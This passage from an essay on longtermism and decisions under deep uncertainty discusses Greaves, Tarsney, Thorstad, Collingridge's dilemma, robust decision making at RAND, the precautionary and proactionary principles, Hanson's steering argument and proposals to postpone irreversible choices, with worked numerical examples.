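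Greaves considers whether people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that some research will either cut the risk of extinction by one in a million or raise it by the same amount, because it could help both doctors and terrorists. If the chance that it cuts the risk is 65%, the research reduces the risk by 0.3 in a million on average. At 45%, it increases the risk by 0.1 in a million. A person who can't narrow the range beyond 45% to 65% doesn't know whether to fund the research, and multiplying both figures by the value of an enormous future makes the choice more important without resolving it.

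It is unclear what such a person should do. Greaves discusses one rule under which either choice is permissible and another under which neither is. Under the rule she finds most promising, there is no definite fact about whether a given choice is permissible, which would explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But she also points out that people face decisions with the same structure when they choose a career or consider having children, and few of them are paralysed.

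### States that tend to persist

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that people can still influence the far future by affecting which of several persistent states the world enters. These are states the world would probably stay in for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and lock-in would produce others. Small disturbances would be unlikely to move the world out of such a state, just as they will not lift a ball out of a deep hole. Someone who makes extinction less likely can therefore know that the difference could last without tracing every later effect.

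The number of lives at stake could be very large. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future lives.

This is a good answer to the worry that every effect fades or becomes untraceable, but people still have to judge which state is better and whether their action makes it more likely. Even survival could be hard to evaluate. Tarsney counts the world as having survived if it contains an intelligent civilisation, and assumes that the civilisation is full of happy lives. Bostrom describes an economy of efficient machines with nobody conscious in it, which might also count as a civilisation but would contain no happiness.

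Tarsney recognises that civilisations might drift between good and bad conditions for so long that survival would have almost no value on average. He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. That is a fair reason to think the average is not close to zero, but it does not show that the average is positive. Showing that would require other reasons, such as the tendency of most beings to seek what is good for them.

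### Thorstad's criticisms

David Thorstad accepts that long-term effects sometimes decide what is best, but argues in *The scope of longtermism* that this happens less often than many longtermists suppose. In *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, Harris explains three obstacles that Thorstad identifies: an action's effects may not persist, people may be unable to predict the ones that do, and they may not recognise the best option even when they have it.

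Thorstad calls the lack of persistence "rapid diminution". Whether it defeats longtermism depends on how quickly large effects become unlikely. If each tenfold increase in the size of a long-run effect makes it 100 times less likely, each step up in size adds only a tenth as much expected value as the one before, and the enormous effects hardly matter. If each tenfold increase makes the effect only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much, and the largest effects dominate.

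When people cannot predict an action's lasting effects, their reasons to expect good and bad effects may cancel out, which Thorstad calls "washing out". His third obstacle is "option unawareness", or not knowing which options exist. Some sequence of ordinary actions today might prevent a disaster in 2400, but nobody can choose it without knowing what it is. Tarsney's all-knowing author would solve this problem.

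Thorstad grants that the American search for large asteroids was an exception. Astronomers could calculate the orbits, a collision would clearly be terrible, and looking through telescopes was unlikely to do much harm. Greaves and Tarsney also note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and choices. The two sides may therefore disagree less about asteroids than about other cases.

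Tarsney's result about uncertainty partly answers Thorstad. Long-term effects could be important even if they will probably fade, because a small chance that they persist could still account for most of the expected value. But this reply works only for someone willing to base decisions on small probabilities of huge payoffs, and it does not help with effects that are as likely to be bad as good.

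In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), Thorstad made a different objection, to the idea that a high risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable. Tarsney's steady formula shows why. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r every year and that a project removes a fraction f of it for one year only. The project's chance of saving civilisation is f × r, and a saved civilisation is worth v / r on average, so the gain is

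f × r × v / r = f × v

Removing a tenth of one year's risk is worth a tenth of a year of civilisation at any yearly risk r, whether 1% or 0.01%. That could still justify a cheap project, but it is far from astronomical. The gain is much larger if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, a hypothesis known as the "time of perils". Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for it.

### Recovery and unknown outcomes

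In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Maya Eden find that the argument for prioritizing the prevention of extinction over that of smaller catastrophes assumes the population would partly recover from a smaller catastrophe. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population returns to its old size within two centuries, the long-run loss is tiny compared with extinction. If the population stays at half for as long as humans exist, half of all future lives are lost, and preventing the disaster could be better than preventing extinction if it is more than twice as easy. In Tarsney's terms, a full recovery is a nullifying event.

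Another difficulty, which Thorstad and Anthony DiGiovanni both wrote about in 2025, is that people may be unaware of the most important outcomes as well as the best options. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. A donor who paid for research on heredity in 1926 could not have considered engineered pathogens. Assigning some probability to "something nobody has thought of" would not have helped much, because the donor would still have had to guess whether the research made such things more likely and whether they would be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss this problem, but critics consider their answer incomplete. Efforts to prevent extinction face it too, because any future that people save will contain outcomes they have not imagined.

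## Ways of acting that need less foresight

People who cannot foresee an action's long-run effects can still look for actions that will do limited harm if they are mistaken. Writers on technology have proposed several ways to do this, all of which depend on some prediction.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Later transport ministers, for example, knew about harms of the car that Daimler had not known about, but they had much less control over it than he did.

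Some writers conclude that regulators should act early. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) criticises one of them, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who prefers "upstream" management to rules made after a technology is entrenched. But acting early solves only half of the dilemma, because regulators know least at that stage.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. He therefore distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also wanted societies to keep several competing technologies in use, even if that meant losing some economies of scale.

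Suppose that a one-off gene treatment and a daily pill improve memory equally well. Over a lifetime the gene treatment costs 10 units and the pill costs 30. If the improvement has a harmful side effect, the gene treatment does 200 units of damage, but people who take the pill can stop after only 20. If p is the chance of the side effect, the pill is the better choice when

30 + 20p < 10 + 200p

which means when p is more than about 11%. Nobody has to know what the side effect would be, or its exact probability. But someone has to judge whether the chance is above or below 11%, and has to be right that stopping the pill would stop the harm.

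Correction also requires people who are willing and able to make it. Collingridge thought that experts committed to a technology would resist criticism of it, and that competitors would concentrate on improving the dominant design instead of exploring others. Genus and Stirling complain that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. This is especially difficult with heritable gene editing, because most of the people affected have not been born.

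*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust fumes will do without understanding the engine, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". The article also disputes Collingridge's leading example, nuclear power. It attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths to Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear power stations are few, expert staff run them, and engineers can add several layers of protection. This answers fears about safety well, but it does not address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear power is expensive and inflexible.

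The article finds that risks are harder to manage when they work through a newly discovered mechanism, depend on how people respond, or come from a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. Many enhancement risks are like this, including the social effects Allenby worried memory pills would have.

### Testing policies against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND, an American research organisation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to try each policy in hundreds or even millions of possible futures, instead of choosing the best policy for the most likely one. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, then search for futures in which it fails. The method is meant for cases in which people cannot agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are,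 or which outcomes are good.

Analysts measure failure by regret, which compares a policy with the best available alternative in the same future:

regret = (result of the best policy in that future) − (result of the chosen policy in that future)

Suppose a government can allow free sale of a new memory drug, release it in stages while monitoring users, or ban it. The table gives an invented net benefit for each policy in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

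| Policy | Drug is safe | Effects are mixed | Drug is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 100 (0) | 40 (10) | −100 (100) | 100 |
| Staged release | 70 (30) | 50 (0) | −20 (20) | 30 |
| Ban | 0 (100) | 0 (50) | 0 (0) | 100 |

If the government thinks the three futures have chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, free sale has the highest expected benefit, at 81 compared with 62.5 for staged release. But staged release is the robust choice, because it is never more than 30 units worse than the best policy for whichever future occurs.

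The government can also ask how wrong its probabilities would have to be to change the best bet. If mixed effects keep their 15% chance, free sale remains better until the chance of harm reaches about 22%. Lempert and colleagues similarly end their analysis by asking how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better bet. This is often easier to answer than how likely those futures are.

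The result depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which countries that adopt the drug early gain a large lead over the rest, with free sale worth 200, staged release 50 and a ban −50. The largest regret for staged release rises to 150, while the largest for free sale stays at 100, so free sale becomes the robust choice.

Lempert and colleagues found the same problem when they demonstrated their method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One policy, which made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster, did well in all three scenarios they had adapted from another research group. When they tried it in a grid of 121 futures, it did extremely badly in many of those where the economy grew faster than technology reduced pollution. All 16 fixed policies they tested failed in at least one future. A policy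 that set a pollution target, but relaxed it if the yearly cost exceeded 1% of national income, did much better, though a computer search still found some futures in which it failed.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles, has used the method on its long-term plan. In 2010 Robert Lempert and David Groves reported that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. In their simulations, the plan became very expensive in far fewer futures when managers could revise it as conditions changed. Expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner also helped. These results do not measure how much money the agency saved in practice.

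The agency had a great advantage over anyone planning for posthumans, because engineers know how rain, reservoirs and pipes behave. Nobody has a model that could show how a society of uploaded minds would respond to a tax, and simulating a million futures with a bad model would not help. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is not diverse enough. A computer can combine assumptions in ways nobody would have thought of, but somebody has to supply the assumptions.

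### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A group of scientists and campaigners issued a stronger version in 1998 after a meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

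Max More wrote his proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable, and an early version puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm. In his Metanexus essay, More adds that the principle calls for thorough attention to side effects and "remote, unforeseen outcomes", and for the best available forecasting methods. Applying it fully therefore takes a good deal of foresight.

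When evidence is scarce, whoever bears the burden of proof usually loses. So the precautionary and proactionary principles can give opposite answers about the same drug just because nobody knows what it does. A strict proactionary rule would have let the growers release the cane toad, and a strict precautionary rule would have kept the Australian ladybird out of California.

Choosing where to place the burden of proof requires a rough estimate of how often enhancements are harmful. Suppose that a harmful enhancement does 20 times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. Allowing untested enhancements is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 21 are harmful. If the damage is only twice the benefit, the threshold is one in three. Nobody has a record of how often radical enhancements are harmful, and the rate for ordinary medicines might be misleading.

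The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything. Banning a drug may leave people to die of the disease it would have treated, so the ban could itself cause harm, and its supporters would have to prove that the ban is safe. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. More's principle has a similar difficulty when one person's innovation restricts somebody else. A clinic that edits embryos exercises its freedom to innovate, but it also makes a choice that the resulting children cannot refuse.

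A sensible compromise would assign the burden of proof according to how easily people could undo a change. A regulator seeking to ban a removable hearing implant would have to show that it was dangerous, while a company seeking to make heritable changes to embryos would have to show that they were safe. This requires less knowledge of the effects than either principle in its strict form, but regulators would have to know which changes people could undo.

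### Looking hard and steering slightly

Robin Hanson's *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much* won a special commendation in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2014 essay contest on how humanity should steer the future. It compares humanity to a person clinging to a log in a wide, fast river at night. Hanson argues that this person should look for rocks ahead and for places she could actually swim to. She should not waste time imagining a nicer river or aim for the best spot in sight, which is probably out of reach.

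Hanson thinks people should first try to predict what will happen if they do nothing to influence the future. Humanity has no world government, its organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead, and coordination gets harder over greater distances and longer periods. He also believes the world today is almost the same as it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

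*The Choice Transition* is more hopeful. It accepts that people in the 1870s did not choose today's world, but points out that humans have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon. The barriers to larger projects may be a matter of degree, in which case better institutions or tools could lower them. The Montreal Protocol also counts against Hanson's claim, at least over decades, since the ozone layer would be in much worse shape if governments had done nothing.

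Hanson's advice requires less power than most plans for the future, but no less foresight. A person who follows it must forecast how the world will develop, and such forecasts have had a mixed record at best over several decades. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define, because the future depends on everybody else's attempts to steer it. *Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the biggest forecasting failures come from misjudging how hard other groups will push.

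The post also disputes Hanson's view that seeing a problem ahead is hard and deciding how to respond is easy. It argues that reformers have often identified a problem correctly and then made things worse. Marx, for example, had reason to fear that industrial workers would remain poor, but communist states did enormous damage with their grand plans. The post concludes that narrow, concrete aims, such as preparing for pandemics, are less likely to backfire than broad ones. It notes that its examples may be selective, since people tend to forget movements that were wrong about the problem.

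A swimmer can easily avoid a rock because she knows that it is dangerous and that her strokes will move her away from it. With enhancement, people can't be sure which outcomes are dangerous or how their actions will affect them. Some people regard uploaded minds as a danger, and others regard them as a route to safety. Even if everyone agreed that a permanent dictatorship was the danger to avoid, they would still have to work out which laws would make one less likely.

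### Postponing irreversible choices

Other writers want humanity to postpone its largest choices until it understands them better. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period after humanity is safe from extinction in which it would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

*How to Make the Future Better*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (Forethought, 2025), lists more immediate ways to keep options open. Governments could delay decisions about who owns or controls space, make any new global institutions explicitly temporary, and try to slow a sudden surge in AI capabilities. These proposals do not require knowing what the best future is, but they assume that people will choose better later and that the options will still be available.

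Temporary arrangements can outlast their purpose. West Germany adopted its 1949 constitution as a provisional one until the country reunited, but Germany kept it after reunification in 1990. Most Germans were happy with the result. A temporary world government might also find reasons to stay, and it would have much more power to do so.

It can also be hard to tell which steps are irreversible. In 1935 the Queensland growers did not think of releasing toads as permanent, and Thomas Midgley could not have known that CFCs would damage the ozone layer for generations. A choice can also become permanent gradually. Each person who takes a memory pill could stop, but if schools and employers redesign their work around people who take it, it may become almost impossible for a whole society to give up the pill.

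People also disagree about what keeping options open means. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on copying minds into machines, entered the same contest as Hanson. He emphasises human adaptability and expects people to revise their goals as they learn more. He thinks humanity would have more options and be harder to wipe out if it could live in other bodies and beyond Earth. Someone who fears that uploaded minds would displace ordinary humans could oppose creating them for the same reason, to keep humanity's options open.

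Delay can also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If a treatment for ageing would postpone a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million earlier deaths. Some delays could also make extinction more likely, for example by holding back a defence against engineered diseases. MacAskill accepts in *How to Make the Future Better* that some of his proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk.

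Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much people will learn from it. Suppose that a change has a 30% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100 units, and that waiting ten years means losing 10 units. If waiting is certain to reveal the danger in time, it prevents an expected loss of 30 units and is worthwhile. If it has only a 20% chance of revealing the danger, it prevents an expected loss of 6 units, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting. The people deciding must therefore predict how much they will learn without knowing what they will learn. Collingridge's dilemma makes this harder, because many effects of a technology appear only after people start to use it. A government might learn less from ten years of debate about memory pills than from one year of a small trial.

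Rivals can also take advantage of a delay. If some countries postpone claiming resources in space while another country claims them, there may be none left by the time the others decide what to do. Countries could prevent this only by agreeing to wait, monitoring one another and punishing anyone who broke the agreement. That raises Hanson's worry again that a power strong enough to protect a long debate could also end it.
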